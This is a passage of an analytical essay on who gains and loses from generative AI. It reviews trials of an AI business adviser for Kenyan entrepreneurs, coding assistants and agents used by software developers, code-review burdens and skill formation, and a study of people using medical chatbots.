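The Kenyan business owners in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* had no expert to check the AI's advice for them, whereas a consulting firm can have a data scientist review a novice's code before anyone relies on it. The owners got advice from an AI on WhatsApp, chose which parts to follow, and bore the losses themselves when it failed. On average, the weaker owners did worse than they would have done without the AI. Otis, Clarke and colleagues, who ran the trial, think these owners picked the wrong advice. The evidence that the AI harmed them is fairly strong, but there is weaker evidence that poor judgement was the cause.

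### The adviser and the guides

The researchers recruited 640 owners across Kenya in 2023, using Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. According to an earlier draft of the article, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), the typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Most owners made between about $15 and $340 a month in profit. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners the AI adviser and the other 318 links to business training guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency.

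The adviser ran on GPT-4, with instructions to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs and avoid costly or high-tech ideas. It answered each question with three to five numbered suggestions, and owners could type a suggestion's number to learn more about it. The researchers warned owners that some advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings like this have little effect.

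The comparison group received the guides so that owners with AI wouldn't report better results merely because they had been offered help. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guides, since fewer than 1% of the comparison group mentioned one when describing changes to their business. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Text-message business training helped Kenyan entrepreneurs briefly, but gains faded* that even business lessons sent by text message to Kenyan owners had only short-lived effects. It is therefore reasonable to treat the guides as a placebo.

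### Measuring a good business

Owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and the past month in three surveys before the lottery and four afterwards. If all their businesses had closed, they entered zero. Otis and colleagues capped extreme values and combined the four measures into an index, expressed in standard deviations of the comparison group's results. Monthly profit in that group had a standard deviation of about 28,000 Kenyan shillings, so an extra 2,800 shillings a month would raise the monthly profit part of the index by 0.1.

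The researchers called owners high performers if their index was above the median before the trial, and low performers if it was below. The index measures the business, not the owner's judgement, since a shop can do well because of its location.

Otis and colleagues compared weak owners who had AI with weak owners who didn't, and did the same for strong owners. Regression to the mean, which may have affected the Alibaba results, therefore can't explain the results here.

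### Who gained and who lost

The published article reports that the AI adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser lowered weak owners' performance by nearly 10% and may have raised strong owners' performance by over 15%. The confidence intervals in this table come from the 2024 draft, and the last column from the published appendix.

| | Published effect of AI | Draft estimate, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Chance of an effect this large if AI did nothing |
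| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All owners | None detected | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | 32% |
| Weak owners | Nearly 10% worse | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | Under 1% |
| Strong owners | Perhaps over 15% better | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | 7% |
| Gap between the two effects | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48) | 1% |

In rough percentages, the interval runs from a 3% loss to a 16% loss for weak owners, and from a 2% loss to a 30% gain for strong owners. The harm is therefore better established than the benefit, even though the estimated benefit is larger.

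The researchers had planned to compare strong and weak owners, which makes it less likely that they found the gap by trying many comparisons. They also planned to compare men with women, and frequent ChatGPT users with everyone else, and found no clear difference in either case. The gap between strong and weak owners remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

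Because the index is based on amounts in shillings, the same percentage gain would look larger in a larger business. That could exaggerate the difference between two gains, but it couldn't make a gain for weak owners look like a loss.

### Similar advice, different changes

To explain the gap, Otis and colleagues looked for where weak and strong owners began to behave differently. Among owners who sent the adviser questions, the weak used it about as much as the strong, with a median of nine messages compared with eight. Both groups asked about similar topics, such as starting a new line of business, managing money and finding customers. The replies also covered similar topics, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions.

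Both groups also seem to have acted on what they read. When owners described recent changes to their businesses in later surveys, they were about three percentage points more likely to use a word if it had appeared in the adviser's replies, after controlling for the words in their own questions.

The two groups differed in the changes they described. Otis and colleagues searched the descriptions for words suggesting discounts or advertising, and for mentions of AI. In this table, the figures for owners with AI are also adjusted for how much each owner wrote.

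| Share of owners mentioning | Weak, no AI | Weak, with AI | Strong, no AI | Strong, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |
| AI | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |

One weak owner with AI reported offering discounts on some products and painting the shop to advertise it. Strong owners more often described changes specific to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, mentions a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories. A car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers. Strong owners with AI also used about a fifth more uncommon words, such as "headphones" and "rabbit", than strong owners without it.

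The researchers conclude that strong owners picked ideas that suited their business, while weak owners followed generic advice that cut their margins or raised their costs. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access."

The table raises a problem for this account, because strong owners without AI mentioned discounts or advertising slightly more often than weak owners with it. If these tactics were bad for every business, strong owners probably wouldn't have favoured them. The adviser made weak owners more like strong ones in this respect, as the assistant at the software firm did for weak support agents, who improved. In Kenya, the same tactics may have suited some businesses better than others.

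The word search is also crude. It counts any word containing "reduc" or "offer" as discounting, so it would include free delivery and an owner who added groceries "to reduce inconvenience to my clients". More importantly, the search identifies which changes owners made but not how each change affected their profits. Otis and colleagues illustrate their theory with a diagram in which price cuts are harmful and adding gaming accessories helps, but they label it as stylised.

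### Poor judgement or too little money?

The researchers inferred owners' judgement from the changes each owner made, without testing it. But weak owners may have made different changes because they had different options. Renting out gaming accessories requires money to buy them. Other strong owners with AI added a salon or began stocking phones and gas cylinders, which also takes money up front. A discount doesn't, so an owner with no savings might choose it even after correctly judging that the gaming accessories were a better idea.

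The same decision could also turn out differently for a business with thin margins. Suppose two shopkeepers each sell 100 bags of flour a week at 100 shillings a bag. One pays 70 shillings for a bag and the other pays 90. Both cut the price by 5% and sell 30% more. The first shopkeeper's weekly gross profit on flour rises from 3,000 to 3,250 shillings, while the second's falls from 1,000 to 650.

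| | Buys at 70 | Buys at 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly profit before the cut | 100 × 30 = 3,000 | 100 × 10 = 1,000 |
| Weekly profit after the cut | 130 × 25 = 3,250 | 130 × 5 = 650 |

The first shopkeeper earns 8% more and the second earns 35% less, although both followed the same advice and predicted their customers' response equally accurately. However, margins can't be the whole explanation, because both shopkeepers' revenue rises in this example, whereas MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that weak owners' revenue fell along with their profit. If price cuts caused this fall in revenue, they must have attracted too few new customers to make up for the lower price.

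Otis and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Strong owners are unlikely to have taken customers from weak ones in the trial, because the participants were scattered across a country of more than 50 million people. Surveys on management practices, time management, technology use and innovation showed no consistent pattern. The researchers also adjusted for the owners' earlier performance and other characteristics. None of this shows whether judgement or money explains the gap, and the article's online appendix reports no test of whether capital or profit margins do.

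The researchers have also changed their explanation. In the 2024 draft, they concluded that weak owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. For example, one owner wrote that a beauty shop had gone from the best-selling in the area to nearly the last, and another had 20,000 shillings to expand a food business. The researchers suggested that even a human mentor could not have helped with some problems without more capital, and said that many of the AI adviser's recommendations were costly to carry out.

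According to the published article, differences in the questions don't appear to explain the gap. But similar topics don't prove that the problems were equally hard, because two owners can ask about the same topic when one is close to bankruptcy and the other is thriving. The draft's evidence was also modest, since its measure of difficulty differed between the two groups by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a difference that could be due to chance.

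The harm is some evidence that owners misjudged the AI's advice. As the worker model implied, owners who bear their own losses shouldn't lose from an optional adviser unless they misjudge it. However, some may have accepted lower profits for a while to win customers, and the trial followed them for only about two months. The harm also doesn't show that weak owners judged worse than strong ones, because strong owners may have made just as many mistakes and had more money to absorb them. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* reports the researchers' view that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes.

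Researchers could separate these explanations by asking owners to rate the same list of suggestions before acting on any. They could also give some owners a cash grant along with the AI adviser. If the grant removed the harm, a lack of money would be the more likely cause. This matters for designing safeguards, because a warning about discounts won't help an owner who can't afford to try anything else.

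### Finding out whether advice worked

Even an owner with good judgement would have trouble checking this kind of advice. A support agent learns within minutes whether a customer can log in, but a shopkeeper may have to buy stock, put it on sale and wait to see whether it sells. In one of the two full conversations in the appendix, a milk seller asked what else to sell. The adviser suggested tea, cereal, bread, sweeteners and other dairy products, and the seller chose dairy products. The seller later said they had no reliable supplier and didn't know why customers disliked the new products. The seller found out that yoghurt "didn't work" only after spending money on it, and the adviser then suggested cheese and milk-based desserts.

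The feedback is also noisy. Suppose a shop's weekly profit averages 5,000 shillings and has a standard deviation of 2,000 from week to week, and a price cut lowers the average by 500. To be reasonably confident that the drop wasn't chance, the owner would need about this many weeks of records both before and after the cut:

n = 8 × (2,000 ÷ 500)² = 128

That is about two and a half years on each side. An owner would notice the effect of a disastrous idea much sooner, but could miss a loss of about 10%, the average harm to weak owners in the trial. The trial needed repeated surveys of more than 600 owners to detect it.

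Customers' opinions are quicker to collect but can mislead. In the other conversation, the owner of a fast-food place beside a minibus terminus pointed out that many customers were passengers passing through, so their views might not reflect everyday trade. The owner, whose business was in the stronger half, also objected that unusual dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them. When the owner asked how many customers a new menu might gain or lose, the adviser replied that this was hard to quantify without data.

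The owner could raise these objections because of knowledge the adviser lacked. AI models may lack such local knowledge especially often in poor, rural places. GiveDirectly's *What 21,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about AI utility in extreme poverty contexts* describes a chatbot that the charity offered to 832 people in rural Rwanda. Its answers about local markets and services were less useful in more rural settings. Users in such places have to supply the missing information themselves, and they may not realise what is missing.

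Checking is easier when the AI produces a document for someone else. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*. The workers verified AI drafts before sending them to clients, replaced unreliable sources and refused to delegate some tasks. They had professional standards to check against and a client who might complain, while an owner deciding whether to cut prices has neither.

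### Later trials of AI business advice

Several organisations have since built similar advisers. The ILO now has one on WhatsApp, based on the same series of guides that the comparison group received. *Africa’s Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with it by July 2026. These figures don't measure whether the entrepreneurs earn more, and use alone is weak evidence of that, because the Kenyan owners harmed by their adviser had used it too.

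Randomised trials are under way. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a plan to compare the business practices, sales and profits of 166 owners in Kampala who have an AI mentor with those of 166 who don't. The trial is about half the size of the Kenyan one, so it may be too small to detect different effects on weak and strong owners. Innovations for Poverty Action is helping to run a randomised pilot of voice-based training and an AI voice chatbot with 1,200 owners in Tanzania.

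*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera et al., 2026) describes another planned trial, which will divide 600 firms into four equal groups. One gets an AI assistant, one gets business-management software, one gets both and one gets neither. Software that records a firm's sales and costs could make advice easier to check, so firms with both tools might avoid some of the mistakes that the assistant alone would lead to. The final survey is due in 2027.

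Human advice can work well in similar settings. *Marketing mentors helped Ugandan small businesses grow in a field experiment* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on a trial with 930 entrepreneurs. Firms paired with volunteer marketers had 52% higher monthly sales and 36% higher profits than firms without them. The volunteers worked on the firms' products and on how the firms could stand out from competitors. Strong owners in Kenya made similarly specific changes with AI. But these averages don't show whether the weakest firms gained.

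Models newer than GPT-4 would probably produce better advice, and more useful questions before it. They still lack details of an owner's margins, savings or customers unless the owner provides them. The new trials in Uganda and Indonesia should show whether better models have removed the harm to weak owners. They may not settle whether owners' judgement caused that harm, because neither trial's public registration lists a measure of how well owners can tell good advice from bad.

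## Programmers and the cost of reviewing code

A programmer can find out within seconds whether a piece of code runs, whereas a Kenyan shopkeeper who cut prices might never learn whether it was a good idea. A compiler, which translates code into instructions a computer can execute, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and automated tests catch some other errors. Both can run hundreds of times a day at almost no cost.

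They are much worse at showing whether code is secure, or whether it is too tangled to change safely later. To judge that, someone has to read the code and usually know the rest of the system too. On most software teams, programmers therefore review each other's work. A programmer submits finished work as a "pull request", a request to add the changes to the shared code, and a colleague, often a more senior one, reads it before approving it. When AI speeds up writing code, who benefits depends partly on who does the reviewing.

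### Code completion at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023 these companies gave some of their software developers access to GitHub Copilot before the others. At that time Copilot suggested the next few lines of code as the developer typed, and the developer accepted or ignored them.

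Developers who used it completed an estimated 26% more pull requests a week.

| | Developers | Effect of using Copilot on weekly pull requests | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 1,521 | +27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 316 | +18% | 19 points |
| Third company | 3,030 | +54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 4,867 | +26% | 10 points |

Even with almost 5,000 people, the combined estimate is compatible with effects from about 6% to 46%, because developers' output varies so much from week to week. Only Microsoft's result is statistically significant by itself. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Its estimate, a 39% fall, was very imprecise, and including it would lower the combined estimate to 21%.

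These figures are for developers who took up Copilot because their company offered it. Many didn't take it up, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks. In the months before the comparison groups got access, developers at Microsoft and Accenture who were offered Copilot completed about 5% more pull requests than those who weren't, a difference that could be due to chance.

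Some developers seem to rely on the compiler to check Copilot's suggestions. At Accenture, developers who used Copilot compiled their code almost twice as often, and the share of attempts that succeeded fell by 17%. They may have been accepting suggestions and compiling to see whether they worked. That is a sensible way to find the errors a compiler can detect, but it misses all others. At Microsoft, the compilation success rate hardly changed, and reviewers approved a larger share of the code they read. Cui and colleagues found no evidence that quality fell there, although a reviewer's approval is weak evidence of how hard the code will be to maintain.

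Only Microsoft supplied data on experience.

| How Cui and colleagues divided Microsoft's developers | Effect on the less experienced or productive half | Effect on the other half | Chance of a difference this large if the true effects were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time at the company | +39% | +13% | 21% |
| Job level | +40% | +7% | 13% |
| Pull requests before the trial | +33% | +24% | 65% |

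All three comparisons suggest levelling, but none is statistically significant. The contrast is larger when Cui and colleagues compare people by whether they were offered Copilot instead of whether they used it. Newer staff who were offered it completed 15% more pull requests, while longer-serving staff who were offered it completed 5% fewer. That difference is partly because newer staff were more likely to try Copilot and keep using it.

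AI could narrow the gap between junior and senior developers even if the juniors were poor checkers. A two-line suggestion takes little checking, and someone who would otherwise have to look up the right command saves more time than someone who knows it. A reviewer also reads the result before it joins the shared code. But the trial counted pull requests, not the time spent reviewing them, and a junior developer who submits 40% more work also gives colleagues about 40% more to read. At Microsoft, most participants got access along with the rest of their team, so extra reviewing may be one reason longer-serving staff completed slightly less, though the difference may equally be due to chance.

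### Experts working on their own projects in 2025

Experienced developers working on code they knew well should have gained a great deal from AI if the ability to check its output were all that mattered. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

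The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers listed the tasks first, they could not appear more productive by splitting one job into several, as is possible when researchers count pull requests. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025.

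Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger cuts, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers forecast fairly accurately which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged only how AI would affect those times.

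Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reading the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its attempts, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Reviewing and cleaning up took 9% of their time, or about 11 of the 119 minutes. That is a substantial amount of time, but it can't explain the whole slowdown, because AI also saved some coding time, which prompting, waiting and idling then used up.

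Preliminary tests by the same researchers suggest that the cleanup involved missing documentation, missing tests or code that didn't follow the project's required style. Agents working alone on some of these projects often had these problems even when they got the main function right. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and their developers knew many conventions that nobody had written down.

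In the formula for net gain, these developers had a high d, the chance of catching an error, but a low T, the value of the time saved. AI can save little time for someone who already knows which line to change, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task the developers knew best. The result therefore rules out the idea that good checkers always gain, but not the testable version of the verification claim, which compares people who would save about the same time. Testing that version would have required a group of novices attempting the same tasks.

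The pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and needed about the same amount of further work after review. The developers seem to have checked the AI's output themselves instead of leaving that work to reviewers.

More strangely, the programmers kept choosing to use the tool. They could work by hand even when AI was allowed, but they used AI on more than four-fifths of those tasks with usable recordings. METR paid them $150 an hour, so working slowly didn't cost them money, and some said AI made the work easier. A few thought the experiment had pushed them to use it more than usual. None of this explains why they believed they had been faster. They could tell good code from bad, but not whether the tool was worth using, which would have required comparing their time with how long the same job would have taken by hand.

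### Faster tools and missing tasks

METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

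A minus sign means that tasks took less time, so the returning developers' estimate moved from a slowdown in the first trial to a speedup. METR's phrase, "a speedup of -18%", is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes the result as essentially unchanged from the first trial, apparently because the new figure was misread as another slowdown. Both later intervals include zero, so the data can't rule out that AI made no difference.

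The true gains were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part in the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

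Suppose new developers' tasks were all of similar length, and they held back a third of them, on which AI would have halved the time. The average saving across all their tasks would then be about 19%, not 4%. METR's researchers believe developers were gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but describe their data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for signs of these hidden gains in the tasks that developers did submit. TFD estimated that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 6% overall, with a cut of 12% where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% elsewhere. Developers may therefore have had some idea of where AI would help. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. TFD arrived at a speedup of about 20% by assuming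 that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of the sample. This is a rough guess, since TFD gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference.

The two trials together suggest that the tools of early 2025 caused the slowdown. The returning developers were the same people, so the change in results didn't require better reviewers. More capable AI saved them more time and probably left them less to clean up.

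### Who benefits from coding agents?

An agent can change many files at once after a developer describes what is needed. The developer types less but has to specify the task well and then judge much more code. If the ability to check code matters, it should matter more with agents than with autocomplete.

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied developers who use Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor's own account of the study, Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, reports that junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while experienced developers were more likely to accept code from agents. An extra 6.6 years of experience went with a 6% higher acceptance rate for agent code, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* That is 6% of the average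 rate, so if developers typically accepted half of an agent's code, those with 6.6 more years of experience would accept 53%.

Schulz suggests that experienced developers may give agents better instructions, feel more confident in judging the results, or hand over more clearly defined tasks. Only the second possibility is about checking. The first has some support, because experienced developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of it.

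How often people accept code is also a poor measure of how well they check it. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted agents' code 14% more often than software engineers did. Designers presumably don't judge code better than engineers. They may have asked for simpler things or looked less closely at what they got. Good instructions can also raise the acceptance rate.

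Output is a better test. Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to more than 30 million contributions to open-source projects. They compared each American developer's output in periods of heavier and lighter AI use. Developers made an estimated 3.6% more commits, or saved sets of changes, at the average level of AI use in late 2024, when AI wrote about 29% of the functions in their code. The whole gain came from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, even though newcomers used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers.

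Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes, but their data don't test this. The data also don't establish that AI caused the extra commits, because a developer might turn to AI when starting an ambitious project and would have made more commits anyway. Commit counts don't distinguish a valuable feature from a corrected typo, and the study leaves code quality for later research.

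This looks like the opposite of the result at Microsoft. The change from autocomplete to agents can't explain much of the gap between Daniotti's and Cui's results, because Daniotti's data stop at the end of 2024 and Cursor had released its agent only that November. Most of the AI-written code in the study must have come from autocomplete and chatbots. The change may explain why Sarkar's two acceptance rates point in opposite directions.

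The developers' circumstances may explain more. A junior developer at Microsoft has passed the company's hiring process, works on tasks suited to the job, and has colleagues who read each pull request. An early-career developer on GitHub, which hosts these projects, may be working alone. If so, the juniors at Microsoft benefited from upstream verification that many of the beginners in Daniotti and colleagues' study lacked. This fits the verification claim well, but the studies differ in too many ways to establish it. Cui and colleagues used random assignment and counted pull requests, while Daniotti and colleagues tracked people over time and counted commits. The difference between juniors and seniors at Microsoft could also be due to chance. A trial that gave AI to beginners, some with a reviewer and some without, would be much more informative.

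### Much more code and slightly more software

Individual developers can produce more code without their teams producing much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 as they adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, then agents that work unattended. The study compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier.

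Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages of software development.

| After adopting all three kinds of tool | Output compared with no AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
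| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

These developers chose when to adopt AI, so some of the increase may reflect other changes in their work. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking that adopters and their matches had similar trends before adoption, and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Any overstatement would probably affect every row, so it wouldn't easily explain why the numbers fall so steeply from top to bottom.

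Their explanation is that AI speeds up the early stages while people still have to review pull requests and prepare releases. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI-made output and the human effort that follows it. A value this low means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. With equal weight on the two, an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, the output of one stage is

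Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code arriving from the stage before and H is the human effort available to deal with it. The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Start with both at 1, so that output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Ten times as much code raises it to 1.26, and no amount of code can raise it further unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over some of what they do.

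Reviewing is only part of that human effort. Somebody also has to decide what to build and when it is ready for customers, and a team may put more features into each release instead of releasing more often. The gap between code and releases therefore doesn't measure how much work checking takes. Customers may also be a limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months, and a growing share of new apps attracted almost nobody. The apps may have been worse, or people may take time to discover them.

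MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect the human stages to become less of a constraint as AI improves. Autocomplete helped only with writing code, but in their model, agents already help at later stages too. Less active developers also saw larger increases than very active ones, which doesn't fully fit Daniotti's results. But less active developers aren't necessarily less skilled, since a senior engineer who manages a team may write little code.

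Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, has more direct evidence on reviewing. *Vibe Coding* reports that in the company's data on 22,000 developers up to May 2026, individual output rose, but time spent on review, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Without a comparison group, these figures can't show that AI was responsible, and Faros has a commercial interest in the problem. The pattern is consistent with developers submitting more code than their colleagues could read properly.

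### When the reviewer pays

Reviewing code is a particular problem for the maintainers of open-source projects, the experienced developers who decide which changes to accept. A company can limit how much code its junior staff submit, but anyone can send a pull request to an open-source project.

Suppose a newcomer used to spend four hours on a fix, and AI cuts that to half an hour. If the newcomer still gives the project four hours a week, the project now receives eight fixes a week instead of one. Each takes the maintainer half an hour to review, so reviewing this newcomer's fixes now takes four hours a week instead of half an hour. A study that measured only the newcomer would show an eightfold gain in productivity. Whether the project gains depends on how many of the eight fixes are worth having and what else the maintainer would have done with the time.

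The checking cost C in the formula has two parts, the author's and the reviewer's. The developers in METR's study cleaned up the AI's code before submitting it, which left their reviewers with little extra to do. A newcomer who can't tell that the documentation is missing, or that the fix breaks one of the project's conventions, leaves the maintainer to find and fix those problems. AI might therefore help weak contributors at the expense of strong ones, even though the strong ones are much better at checking.

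It isn't clear how large this burden is. Daniotti and colleagues cite research in which giving senior developers access to AI let them spend less time on coordination and more on coding, the opposite of what a heavy review burden would do. But that research concerns experts' own use of AI. A maintainer may save time by using AI and lose it again reviewing other people's AI-written code. Automated tests can reject some of this code before the maintainer sees it, but not code that works and is badly designed.

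### Learning to find the bug

Today's reviewers learned to spot bad code partly by writing it and then working out why it failed. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether developers still learn this when AI helps them. The study was part of a research programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

The 52 developers in the study, most with at least four years' experience, had to learn Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Trio was new to all of them. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why a program goes wrong).

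Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that those who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. But everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The largest gap was on debugging. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the debugging comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but debugging is the skill that someone checking AI code needs most.

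People who used the assistant in different ways got very different scores.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check and fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
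| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The people who left the checking to the AI learned least and were the slowest. Those who asked only about concepts made many errors but fixed them without help, and still finished faster than most. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Someone already struggling would be more likely to keep asking the AI to fix things and to do badly on the quiz, whichever approach they took. To find out whether the approach matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different ways of using the assistant.

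This result is worse than those from the trials of people working outside their training, none of which found that AI reduced learning. The difference may come from how the studies tested learning. The German apprentices, for example, answered questions about the topic of each task, whereas Shen and Tamkin asked developers to find faults in code, a skill people may learn mainly by making mistakes.

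A small loss of debugging skill could be expensive because it affects all the code a developer checks later. Suppose one AI-written change in ten contains a bug that costs $1,000 if it reaches users. A developer who catches 60% of these bugs lets through an average of $40 of damage per change, and one who catches 45% lets through $55. At 200 changes a year, the difference is $3,000 every year, whereas any time saved by learning the library with AI is saved only once.

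However, the developers took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody tested them again. People who go on to use Trio every week might catch up. They might also have an AI that finds most of the bugs, in which case a weaker grasp of the library would matter less than it seems from these figures.

Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI was quicker but shallower than learning from documentation and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer needed to ask colleagues which library to use or how to write a command. That gives senior developers back some of the time they lose to reviewing. The juniors still asked them about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. Developers in METR's study also said that AI made poor use of unwritten knowledge about their projects. So on these points a junior developer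 can't rely on the AI to check its own code and still has to find someone who knows the answer.

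## Members of the public seeking medical advice

A junior developer who can't tell whether AI-written code suits the project can ask a colleague, but someone who gets a bad headache at home in the evening may have to judge a chatbot's answer alone. In a large randomised trial, people who used a chatbot for medical cases like this were worse at working out what might be wrong than people who used their usual sources. The chatbots did very well when researchers gave them the same cases directly.

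### Ten cases, with and without a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports an Oxford-led study of 1,298 British adults, conducted in late 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

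Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions relevant to their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included any of them.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a comparison group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the comparison group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the chatbots without a human user. The comparison group's 47% in this table comes from The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*.

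| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | No clear difference from chatbot users |

The chatbots were much worse at recommending an action than at naming conditions. Someone who gave a chatbot the whole scenario and always followed its recommendation would have chosen the wrong action 44% of the time.

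Many people in the comparison group used the NHS website, where clinicians review the medical pages, while the chatbot users got answers that no one had checked. This may be why the comparison group named relevant conditions more often, although the trial didn't test that explanation. The comparison group didn't choose the right action more often than the chatbot users.

### Where the right answers went missing

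Out of every 100 scenarios, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 when given the full text, but in only about 69 when talking to users. Users then included a relevant condition in about 34 of their final answers. The number therefore fell by about 26 during the conversation and by another 35 after it. Users' failure to recognise good output can explain only the second drop, so it accounts for at most 35 of the 61 lost answers, a little over half.

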